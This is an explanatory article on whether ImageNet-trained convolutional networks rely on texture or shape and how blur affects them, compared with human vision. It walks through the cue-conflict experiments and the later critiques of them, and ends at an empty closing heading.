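# Texture bias and sensitivity to blur in convolutional neural networks, compared with human vision

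## What are texture, shape and blur, and how does a convolutional network classify a picture?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image classifier built from layers of small filters that slide over a picture. After 2012, CNNs became the standard tool for identifying the object in a photograph, and neuroscientists also use them as models of the visual system. When an object's surface texture matches one category and its shape matches another, many CNNs classify it by texture, while most people classify it by shape. CNNs also usually lose more accuracy than people do when pictures are blurred, according to Lindsay's (2020) review, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*.

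Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the first difference widely known with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They showed people and networks pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The difference is still disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) used a different test and reached the opposite conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Much of the argument depends on what the words texture, shape and blur mean, and on what happens to a picture inside the network.

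### From pixels to class scores

In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a bar at one angle and in one place, and others that respond to the same angle anywhere in a small neighbourhood. Kunihiko Fukushima built both kinds into a computer model in 1980, as Lindsay recounts, which led to the two basic operations of a CNN, convolution and pooling.

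*Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) describes the layout of the network VGG-19. A colour photograph of a tabby cat, 224 pixels on a side, enters this network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A filter in the first layer is a block of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, multiplies each of the 27 pixel values by its weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation, a process called convolution. The result is a feature map, a new grid as large as the photograph, with high values wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge leaning left. The weights stay the same across the whole picture, so the network treats a whisker on the left and a whisker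 on the right the same way. The network learns the weights, and therefore the patterns, during training.

VGG-19 has 64 filters in its first layer, which produce 64 feature maps. The filters in the second layer work on those maps instead of on pixels, so each has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights and can respond to a combination of features, such as two edges that meet in a corner. Every few layers, the network pools each map by dividing it into 2 × 2 blocks and keeping only the largest value in each, which halves the map's width and height. Over 16 convolutional layers and five pooling steps, the maps shrink from 224 values on a side to 7, while their number grows from 64 to 512. The patterns that the filters respond to most strongly also become more complex, from striped patches in the first layer to parts of objects and sometimes whole faces in the later ones.

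Each value in a late map depends on a sizeable region of the photograph, called its receptive field. This region is 3 pixels wide after one 3 × 3 convolution and 5 pixels wide after two. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derive the general rule in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The width starts at 1, and each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all the layers before it. Two 3 × 3 convolutions, a 2 × 2 pooling step and one more 3 × 3 convolution therefore give 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10 pixels. The last convolution adds 4 pixels instead of 2 because the pooling step moves two pixels at a time.

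By this rule, the receptive field at the final maps is 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, the eight-layer network that made CNNs popular in 2012. It is 212 pixels wide in VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, it is 483 pixels, wider than the whole photograph. The area that strongly affects a unit is smaller than these widths suggest. Araujo and colleagues note that pixels near the centre of the field have more paths to the output and so carry more weight, and that measured influence falls off from the centre in a bell-shaped curve. A unit whose field covers the whole cat may still depend mostly on one part of the cat.

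ResNet-50's convolutional layers produce a final set of 2,048 maps, each with 7 × 7 values. The network averages the 49 values in each map, then computes a score for every class as a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages. It outputs the class with the highest score. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced the averaging step, called global average pooling, partly because it "sums out the spatial information" and so makes the network less sensitive to shifts in the object's position.

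Max pooling discards a little information about position, because it keeps the largest of four values and no record of which one it was. The final average discards far more, since reordering the 49 values in a map changes neither the average nor any class score. *Wise-SrNet* (2021) treats this loss as a defect that grows with the size of the map, because a 16 × 16 map has 256 values reduced to one average.

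Averaging and weighted sums are both linear, so the score for "tabby cat" equals a constant plus the average of 49 local scores, one for each position in the grid. A patch of fur adds its share wherever it lies. The arrangement of the parts can affect the score only if some filter before the average responds to that arrangement. Older networks such as VGG-19 differ because they pass the final maps to layers that have a separate weight for each position.

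Averaging still preserves some information about position. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed a small picture in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to name the cell from the averaged maps alone. It was right every time, on grids of up to 7 × 7 cells, because each map had come to represent one place. In a second network they shuffled the order of the averaged values, and accuracy on the 7 × 7 grid was only about 21%. The information preserved in this way is about where an object is in the frame, not how its parts are arranged, such as whether the cat's ears sit above its eyes.

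### ImageNet and the 16 categories

A network gets both its weights and its list of classes from its training pictures, which for most networks in this field come from ImageNet. The full collection holds about 14 million images in 20,000 classes, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. Networks normally train on a subset of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of these classes are narrow. "Tabby cat" and "Siamese cat" are separate classes, and dogs are divided into dozens of breeds.

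Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on 16 everyday categories, because a test with 1,000 possible answers would mostly measure people's vocabulary. The categories were five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). They matched the networks' answers to these categories with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". Burgert and colleagues use a similar set. They turn the class scores into probabilities and add up the probabilities of all the narrow classes in each category. Random guessing among 16 categories is right about 6% of the time.

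### Texture, local shape and global shape

Texture is a pattern of surface detail that repeats and stays recognisable in a small patch. The cat's fur is texture, and a square of it from the flank looks much like one from the back. Local shape means the edges, corners and parts that fit in a small region, such as the cat's pointed ear. Global shape is the overall outline and the arrangement of the parts, with the ears on top of the head and the tail at the far end, so it can't be seen in any one small region.

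Researchers define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues define it as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", meaning that averages are the same in every part of the region. By this definition, a single bottle is an object but a crowd of bottles is a texture. Burgert and colleagues emphasize fine detail, describing texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and small surface details. A tabby's broad stripes are clearly texture under the first definition but a doubtful case under the second. The difference matters for blur, which removes fine detail but leaves coarse repetition.

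If a texture looks the same everywhere, a description of it can leave position out. Béla Julesz, who studied texture perception from the 1960s on, proposed that people tell textures apart by local correlations between visual features. Gatys and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation on a CNN. Let F(i, k) be the response of filter i at position k in some layer. The Gram matrix of that layer has one entry for each pair of filters:

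G(i, j) = Σₖ F(i, k) · F(j, k)

The sum runs over all positions. Suppose there are only four positions, and a filter for thin stripes gives the responses 2, 0, 2, 0 while a filter for orange gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The entry for the pair is 2·1 + 0·0 + 2·1 + 0·0 = 4. If the strong responses of both filters move to the first two positions (2, 2, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0), the entry is still 4. If the stripes stay in their original positions and orange appears only in the other two (2, 0, 2, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1), the entry is 0. The entry therefore measures how strongly stripes and orange occur together, but not where.

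Gatys and colleagues tested whether these numbers capture a texture by starting from random noise and changing its pixels step by step until its Gram matrices matched those of a real texture. Matching only the first layer produced an image with little structure. Matching all layers up to the fourth pooling step produced images almost indistinguishable from the original for natural textures, although very regular patterns such as brick walls sometimes failed. When they applied the method to a photograph that was not a texture, it preserved local pieces of the picture but scrambled their arrangement. The pieces grew larger as more layers were matched, because later layers have larger receptive fields. A Gram matrix from a late layer can therefore capture a good deal of local shape as well as texture.

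It also contains most of the information VGG-19 needs to name the object. When Gatys and colleagues gave a linear classifier only the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer, the correct ImageNet class was among its top five predictions for 87.7% of pictures, compared with 88.6% for the full network.

The Gram matrix matches what people mean by texture less well. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) sorted 5,640 texture pictures into 47 groups by their Gram matrices and compared the groups with 47 human labels, such as striped, bumpy and woven. The best grouping from the 12 CNNs tested gave about 2.7 bits of information about the human labels, roughly half of the 5.5 bits for a perfect match.

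### Spatial frequency and blur

Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image. A pattern of soft stripes at 0.05 cycles per pixel goes from light to dark and back every 20 pixels, and one at 0.25 cycles per pixel does so every 4. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, at 0.5 cycles per pixel. Any picture is a sum of such waves at many frequencies and angles. The low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade, and the high ones carry fine details, such as a cat's whiskers, the example given in the textbook chapter *Advanced Image Representation*. In experiments with people, researchers usually use cycles per degree of visual angle, because human sensitivity to contrast depends on the frequency at the retina, which rises as the viewer steps back from the picture.

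Blur is a low-pass filter: it keeps coarse variation and removes fine variation. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, in which the weights follow a bell curve of width σ, in pixels. The textbook chapter MIT's *Blur Filters* gives the Fourier transform of this curve, which shows what the blur does to each frequency. With frequency f in cycles per pixel, the share of contrast that survives is

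exp(−2π²σ²f²)

For σ = 2, the factor 2π²σ² is about 79. At f = 0.05, f² is 0.0025, so the exponent is −0.197 and about 82% of the contrast remains. At f = 0.25, the exponent is −4.93 and 0.7% of the contrast remains. The table also includes some wider blurs.

| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Length of one cycle | σ = 2 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 40 pixels | 95% | 82% | 45% |
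| 0.05 | 20 pixels | 82% | 45% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 10 pixels | 45% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 4 pixels | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The width σ and the frequency f enter the formula only as a product, so doubling σ has the same effect on a coarse pattern as the original σ has on a pattern twice as fine. The effect of a given σ therefore also depends on the size of the picture. For example, σ = 2 on a photograph 224 pixels wide is the same blur as σ = 4 on one 448 pixels wide.

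On the 224-pixel cat, a blur of σ = 2 almost erases fur whose hairs repeat every 4 pixels. A whisker one pixel wide keeps about a fifth of its contrast and is smeared over the neighbouring pixels. Tabby stripes 20 pixels apart remain nearly intact, as does an ear 30 pixels wide, though its tip is rounder. The outline stays where it was, but each sharp edge becomes a ramp about 5 pixels wide. Blur at this strength is thus an imperfect way to remove texture, because it leaves coarse texture in place and does some damage to local shape. Burgert and colleagues measured both effects on 800 ImageNet photographs. After Gaussian blur with σ = 2, about 31% of the high-frequency energy remained by their measure, and the similarity of the edges to those of the original had fallen to 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match.

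Blur in real photographs often isn't Gaussian. Motion blur, as modelled in *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications*, smears each point along a line that matches the movement in length and direction, so stripes parallel to the movement stay sharp. Lowering the resolution leaves fewer pixels, which cannot represent any frequency above half a cycle per new pixel. Without smoothing beforehand, some fine patterns turn into false coarse ones. Defocus spreads each point into an evenly filled disc. Strasburger, Bach and Heinrich (2018) explain in *Blur Unblurred* that a disc can make a fine pattern vanish but leave a still finer one visible with light and dark reversed, which a Gaussian never does. In *Creating correct blur and its effect on accommodation*, a Gaussian matched as closely as possible to such a disc degraded the picture more than the disc did, so accuracy under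 Gaussian blur is only a rough guide to accuracy on out-of-focus photographs.

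## Do networks follow texture when it conflicts with shape?

An ordinary photograph of a cat can't show whether a network relies on texture or shape, because the fur and the outline both identify the animal as a cat. In 2018 two research groups, one in Tübingen and one mostly in Los Angeles, ran experiments that separated the two cues. The claim that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape comes from these experiments.

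### Removing one cue at a time

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of their 16 categories. From each photograph they made a greyscale version, a solid black silhouette of the object, and a line drawing that keeps only the edges. They showed these pictures to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, a network from 2014.

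Both people and networks recognised almost all the colour photographs, and they did equally well in greyscale. The networks were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on edge drawings. Silhouettes and edge drawings preserve the outline and remove most of the texture, so the networks may have done worse because they need texture, or because the pictures were unfamiliar. A network trained on photographs has had no practice with cats shown as solid black shapes or thin lines, and CNNs tend to do badly on any picture whose overall statistics differ from those of their training set. Geirhos and colleagues therefore didn't base their case on these results. A fairer test needed pictures with as much surface detail as a photograph, in which shape and texture pointed to different answers.

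### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues made such pictures by style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016 as an extension of their texture method. It takes one picture for its content (the cat) and another for its style (a patch of elephant skin). A computer then changes the pixels of a third picture, step by step, to reduce the error

E = α · Σ (F − F_cat)² + β · Σ (G − G_elephant)²

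In the first sum, F is the response of each filter at each position in a late layer of a CNN, and F_cat is the corresponding response to the cat photograph. This term is small only if the ears, back and tail stay where they were. In the second sum, G stands for the entries of the Gram matrices, so this term is small if the picture has the same mixture of wrinkles and greys as the elephant skin, in any arrangement. The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms. The result is a cat-shaped figure covered in elephant skin, with the skin texture spreading over the background too.

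One of these pictures, a cat with elephant skin, came to represent the debate. ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 71.1% to "tabby cat" for the original cat photograph. For the cat with elephant skin, it assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving about 0.1% for all other classes, including cats.

The textures came from 48 photographs, three per category. Those for animals were close-ups of skin or fur, and those for man-made objects, such as bottles, mostly showed many of the same object together. Geirhos and colleagues used only object and texture photographs that all four networks classified correctly, so a network that missed the cat in the combined picture had recognised it in the original photograph. They made five pictures for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture, or 1,280 in total. Shape and texture came from the same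 category in 80 of these and conflicted in the other 1,200.

Ten people classified the pictures in a dark cabin. In each trial, they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the picture for 200 milliseconds, and then a mask of random noise for another 200. They had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture and included the statement that "there is no right or wrong answer". The short viewing time and the mask were meant to make the comparison with CNNs fairer. A standard CNN passes a picture through its layers once, but the brain also sends signals from later stages back to earlier ones, and a noise mask limits that feedback.

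This procedure came from an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). They summed each network's probabilities within a category, as Burgert and colleagues later did, and took the category with the largest sum as the network's answer. For example, if a network gives 20% to "tabby cat", 15% to "Siamese cat" and 30% to "Indian elephant", and nothing to other cats or elephants, its answer is "cat", by 35% to 30%.

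Some answers match neither cue, for example "chair" for the cat with elephant skin. The measure of shape bias leaves these out. If S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Suppose a network's answers match the shape in 180 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture in 620 and neither in 400. Its shape bias is 180 / 800, or 22.5%, although it followed shape in only 15% of all the pictures. A second network with 18 shape answers, 62 texture answers and 1,120 answers that match neither would have the same shape bias, despite missing both cues in 93% of the pictures. Shape bias therefore has to be read together with the share of answers that match either cue. Geirhos and colleagues plotted both, and noted that a substantial fraction of their pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

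Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people and networks differed sharply:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The three newer networks had a stronger texture bias than AlexNet, the oldest. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar bias in a much deeper network, ResNet-152, in a very compact one, and in a ResNet-101 trained on a different collection of photographs, Open Images. They didn't think the bias was built into the design of CNNs, because a ResNet-50 they trained on repainted photographs favoured shape.

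Two more groups of ten people saw the same pictures with different instructions. The group told to report the shape gave almost the same answers as the original group, which suggests that people use shape by default. The group told to ignore the shape and report the texture still mostly chose the shape. Guessing what the experimenter wanted therefore cannot fully explain people's 95.9% preference for shape.

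### How general is the human preference for shape?

Psychologists used the term "shape bias" before it became a score for networks. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar U-shaped wooden object and called it a "dax". As Scientific American describes the experiment, they then brought out seven other objects and asked the children which were also daxes. Some of these objects had the dax's shape but were a different size or made of cloth or sponge, while others matched its size and texture but not its shape. According to a grant summary on Grantome, two- and three-year-olds and adults all extended the name to objects of the same shape, whatever their size or texture.

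That experiment tests how people interpret a new word, not how they recognise a cat. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, point out that the objects in this task are very simple and the matches are exact, so a child needs to know that shape matters more than colour or texture, but not how the parts of a complicated object fit together. The preference also depends on the question. *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* notes that young children don't show the same bias when they are asked to find a matching object without hearing a name. When adults name an object, its function can matter more than its shape, according to *Beyond the Shape of Things*.

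Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, showed 240 of the original style-transfer pictures to 52 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and to three adults. In a task presented as a game, participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then pointed to an icon on a printed sheet with no time limit. Shape bias was about 88% in the youngest group, aged 4 to 6, and between 88% and 97% in the older groups. Children of four already recognise these pictures much as adults do, although the study can't show how they came to do so. None of the networks in the study, including one trained on 3.6 billion images, had a shape bias comparable to that of people.

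### When the texture stays inside the outline

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues in Los Angeles (2018) combined the cues more simply. They took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, and filled each with the surface of something else. Examples included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, a camel with zebra stripes and an otter with the surface of a speedometer. The texture stopped at the outline, so the shape was sharp and complete. In pilot tests, people readily named all the shapes.

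VGG-19 usually recognised neither the shape nor the texture. Its first choice among all 1,000 ImageNet classes matched the shape for 5 of the 40 pictures and the texture for 4. The correct shape ranked 209th on average. For an aeroplane with otter fur, the network's top three answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

The formula for shape bias would give 5 / 9, or 56%, but nine pictures are far too few to support even a slight preference for shape. Baker and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the shape and texture labels for all 40 pictures, whether or not either label was the first choice. The texture label had the higher probability for 23 pictures and the shape label for 17. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

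Geirhos and colleagues also tested filled silhouettes as a check on their main experiment. The 32 people who saw them again preferred shape, and the networks again leaned towards texture, but less strongly than with style transfer. The researchers considered these pictures harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separate in them.

A much larger experiment from Baker's present group has since produced a result further towards shape. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) rendered each of 100 computer models from 12 directions with each of 100 textures, which made 120,000 pictures. The models came from ten categories of object, such as elephants, mugs and helmets. In one version the texture filled a flat silhouette, and in the other the object kept its shading and the shadows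 that its parts cast on each other. They tested three differently trained versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, which compare patches of the picture with one another instead of relying on convolution.

With flat silhouettes, the networks on average classified 35% of the pictures by shape and 27% by texture, a shape bias of 56%. With shading, the shares were 46% and 19%, and the shape bias rose to 70%. The ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training had a shape bias of 56% on the flat pictures and 69% on the shaded ones, while the same architecture had scored 22.1% on the style-transfer pictures. The two experiments used different objects, categories, backgrounds and placement of texture, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these. Still, ResNet-50 preferred texture when the cues were combined in some ways and not in others. Other researchers doubt the style-transfer pictures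 themselves. For example, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that these pictures can give unstable estimates of bias.

People were still far better than the networks at using shape. Cutler and colleagues told 125 students which cue to report, and on the flat pictures the students were right 87% of the time for shape and 56% for texture. The networks' lack of such an instruction can't account for the gap, because none of the five would have reached 87% even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer.

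The benefit of shading also depended on viewing angle, in opposite ways for people and networks. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% when they saw an object from an unusual angle, such as from behind, but made no significant difference from a familiar angle. The networks gained 12 percentage points at familiar angles and 8 at unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from differences in accuracy, not from measurements inside the networks.

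### Local contour and global shape

A network that prefers texture may still have information about shape but give it little weight. Baker and colleagues tested this by removing the competing texture. They first used photographs of 20 glass figurines, which have the shape of an animal or object but the surface texture of glass. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet gave a correct first answer for any of them. VGG-19's first choice was "web site" for a goose and "can opener" for a polar bear. It had the right answer among its top five for two figurines, a shark and a grand piano, but then failed on five other glass pianos. Forty outline drawings also produced no correct first answers, and VGG-19's top five included the correct label for two of them. "Envelope" was among its top five answers for 19 of the drawings, perhaps because an envelope is also a white area with thin dark lines.

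For black silhouettes, by contrast, VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for 20 of 40, and AlexNet for 15. A silhouette has no texture, so the networks must have used something about the contour. But the fill colour also mattered, as VGG-19's score fell to 9 when the same silhouettes were red and to 7 when they were white on black.

One silhouette showed a bear whose curves had been replaced mostly by straight lines. People still saw a bear, but VGG-19's top answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have little in common with the altered bear except some straight edges. Based on such mistakes, Baker and colleagues proposed that the networks recognise local contour, such as the curve of a handle or the claw of a hammer, but not global shape. This would also explain why man-made objects were easier for the networks to recognise. A hammer has a part that few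 other things have, whereas many animals have similar legs and backs and differ mainly in their proportions.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea on six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They first cut each one up and rearranged the parts, which preserves most of the local contour but destroys the global shape. VGG-19 still had the correct label in its top five for five of the six, and its answer for the shirt was "sweatshirt". Ten students who saw each picture for one second named only about 28% of the scrambled objects, compared with 97% of a set of intact ones. The researchers then gave the original silhouettes a sawtooth edge, which preserves the global shape but disrupts the local contour. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for none of the six, and several of its answers were curly-haired dogs.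 Another ten students named 92% of the sawtooth-edged objects correctly.

The reversal is striking, but it comes from only six pictures and one network. The scoring also favoured the network on the scrambled pictures, because it had five attempts at each and people had one. The objection that Geirhos and colleagues raised against their own silhouettes also applies to the sawtooth pictures, because a jagged black camel is unlike anything in ImageNet. The result for the scrambled pictures is harder to dismiss, because VGG-19 recognised them even though they were no more familiar than the sawtooth ones. It supports the limited conclusion that, for some objects, this network needed the parts but not their arrangement.

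Baker and colleagues went further, writing that networks trained for object recognition do not appear to represent global shape at all. They suspected that even special training would not teach a CNN to classify by global shape alone. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, found evidence against such a general claim. They trained a first network whose units could each respond only to a limited region of the picture, so its output was roughly a map of object parts. A second network, which could combine parts from the whole picture, then learned to classify from this map. The second network improved accuracy only a little on ImageNet and on a set of animal photographs. On human-drawn sketches, which have no texture, it improved accuracy a great deal when the first network's regions were small. Farahat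 and colleagues concluded that CNNs can learn how parts are arranged over fairly long distances, up to an intermediate scale, and that the extent depends on the training pictures and even on the class within ImageNet.

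## Does the cue-conflict test measure what it claims to?

ResNet-50's shape bias of 22.1% comes from one set of 1,200 pictures, one way of combining shape with texture, and one formula. Researchers have since scored many other networks on the same pictures, so any fault in the test affects those scores too. In 2025 and 2026, Burgert and colleagues and Kim and colleagues argued that the test has several faults, and each group proposed a replacement.

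### Texture in the background

Burgert and colleagues object that the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. This gives texture an unfair advantage, because a CNN adds up evidence from every part of the picture. If the cat covers 20 of the 49 positions that ResNet-50 averages, only about 20 can add evidence for "cat", while all 49 can add evidence for "elephant".

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake had already tested this in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) by fading the background to white and leaving the texture inside the outline. They also scored the networks differently, by comparing each picture with two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture, and checking which was closer to it in the values the network computes just before its class scores. With the original background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50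 matched by shape only 2% of the time. With a white background, it matched by shape slightly more often than by texture, and the transformers in the study matched by shape 70% to 80% of the time.

An untrained ResNet-50 also matched by shape, which suggests that the method partly measures how much two outlines overlap. But networks still favoured shape after Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, and the background had a very similar effect under the original scoring method. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) masked the background texture for 86 networks. Shape bias rose consistently, by about as much as it does when a network is trained on repainted photographs.

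The background pushes scores towards texture, so 22.1% is probably too low as a general estimate of how often ResNet-50 follows shape. But the background can't explain the difference between networks and people, because people saw the same backgrounds and still followed shape 95.9% of the time.

### Shape in the textures

Many of the texture photographs for man-made categories show crowds of whole objects. One picture that Burgert and colleagues criticise has the shape of a boat and the texture of chairs, with parts of the chairs still visible. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised a chair's shape. Kim and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they compared each class's accuracy on the style-transfer pictures with its accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. The classes that networks recognised well by texture tended to be those they also recognised well from shape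 alone.

Geirhos and colleagues had allowed for this by defining texture so that it can contain small shapes, as long as they repeat. They claimed that networks use local information instead of the global shape of an object, and a repeated chair leg is local information. The objection also barely applies to elephant skin or bear fur. But it does weaken a broader claim that many readers took from the experiment, that networks recognise objects by their surface patterns.

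People also find the textures hard to identify. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the style-transfer pictures, the participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. People may therefore favour shape partly because they fail to recognise the texture. They would still differ from CNNs, which on average recognised the textures in these pictures more often than the shapes.

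### Silhouettes as answers

Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues suggest that a person who noticed both a cat and elephant skin might choose the icon that resembled the outline. Geirhos and colleagues told one group to report the texture, and that group still mostly chose the shape. But the group clicked on the same icons, so its answers don't settle whether the icons influenced people's choices.

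Burgert and colleagues gave their participants written names instead of icons, but showed them no pictures with conflicting cues. Repeating the original experiment with written names would show how much the icons matter. The icons would need to have a very large effect to explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points between people and ResNet-50, and they can't have affected the networks' scores.

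### The ratio and the list of labels

Kim and colleagues criticise shape bias for ignoring how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The score can also rise while shape recognition gets worse. If retraining lowers a network's shape recognition from 20% to 15% and its texture recognition from 60% to 15%, its shape bias doubles from 25% to 50%.

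This is a serious problem for anyone who uses shape bias to measure progress, but it matters less for the original question of which cue determines the answer when one of them does. Scoring the cues separately doesn't necessarily overturn the older results. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification and Segmentation* (2025) proposes a measure based on separate shape and texture pictures, and describes it as closely aligned with the cue-conflict score.

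Kim and colleagues also object to the short list of labels. A network might rank "rabbit" first for a picture and "cat" second. If "rabbit" isn't on the list, the test records "cat" and gives the network credit for it. When choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the CNNs they tested identified the shape in 4% of the style-transfer pictures and the texture in 21%. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%.

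Restricting the labels greatly inflates accuracy but hardly changes ResNet-50's shape bias. Kim and colleagues' own tables put that bias at 18% to 19% with all the labels and 22% with the short list. People also chose from 16 categories, so giving the networks all 1,000 labels would make the comparison less equal.

### Removing one cue from a photograph

Burgert and colleagues avoid conflict altogether. Their method, feature suppression, removes one kind of information from an ordinary photograph and measures how much accuracy falls. They took 50 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

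- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape as well, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter. It averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives less weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so it smooths the fur more than the edge between the cat and the background.
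- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty adults each saw every photograph once, in one of its five versions, for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. They then chose one of 16 names or "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category had a total probability above 50%, although using the most probable category as the answer gave a similar pattern. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept.

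| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a CNN from 2023) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on captioned pictures) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and that the standard ones rely mostly on local shape. The shuffled pictures are good evidence that texture alone is not enough. A square of fur 37 pixels wide still looks like fur, and shuffling the squares did not change either of the researchers' two measures of texture. A network that could classify pictures by texture alone should have kept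 much more than 28% of its accuracy.

The pattern also holds beyond these 800 photographs. Over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 24% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle and 62% after smoothing, and 88% of the classes lost more accuracy from the shuffle than from smoothing. Corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which all have a distinctive repeating pattern, were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

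### Do the filters remove what they should?

The filters differ in strength, although the comparison between texture and local shape assumes that they are equally strong. With nearly the same settings as in the experiment, the bilateral filter left about 49% of the high-frequency energy in the photographs. The 6 × 6 shuffle reduced the edges' similarity to the original edges to about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. It is therefore misleading to say that ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy "without texture", because much of the texture remains. A stronger filter would presumably reduce accuracy further, but it would also damage the edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter can remove one feature completely and leave the others intact.

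Shuffling also adds straight seams between the squares. To measure their effect, the researchers copied the seams from an 8 × 8 shuffle onto the unshuffled photograph. The seams alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 0.54, compared with 0.07 for the full shuffle, so they may account for about half of the loss. ConvNeXt V2 gives clearer evidence that local arrangement matters, because it scored 0.91 with the seams alone and 0.35 with the full shuffle.

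Another weakness is that Burgert and colleagues mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, which may have made the network look more robust than it is. This may be partly why the network lost 20% of its accuracy when these photographs were smoothed but an average of 38% across all ImageNet classes, although choosing among 1,000 classes is also harder.

Modern training also partly prepared the networks for the task. The recipe for the better ResNet-50 includes pictures with rectangles erased or pasted in from other photographs. As Burgert and colleagues point out, this training resembles patch shuffling, so part of the improvement from 28% to 62% may come from familiarity with broken-up pictures.

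### A refutation or a new name?

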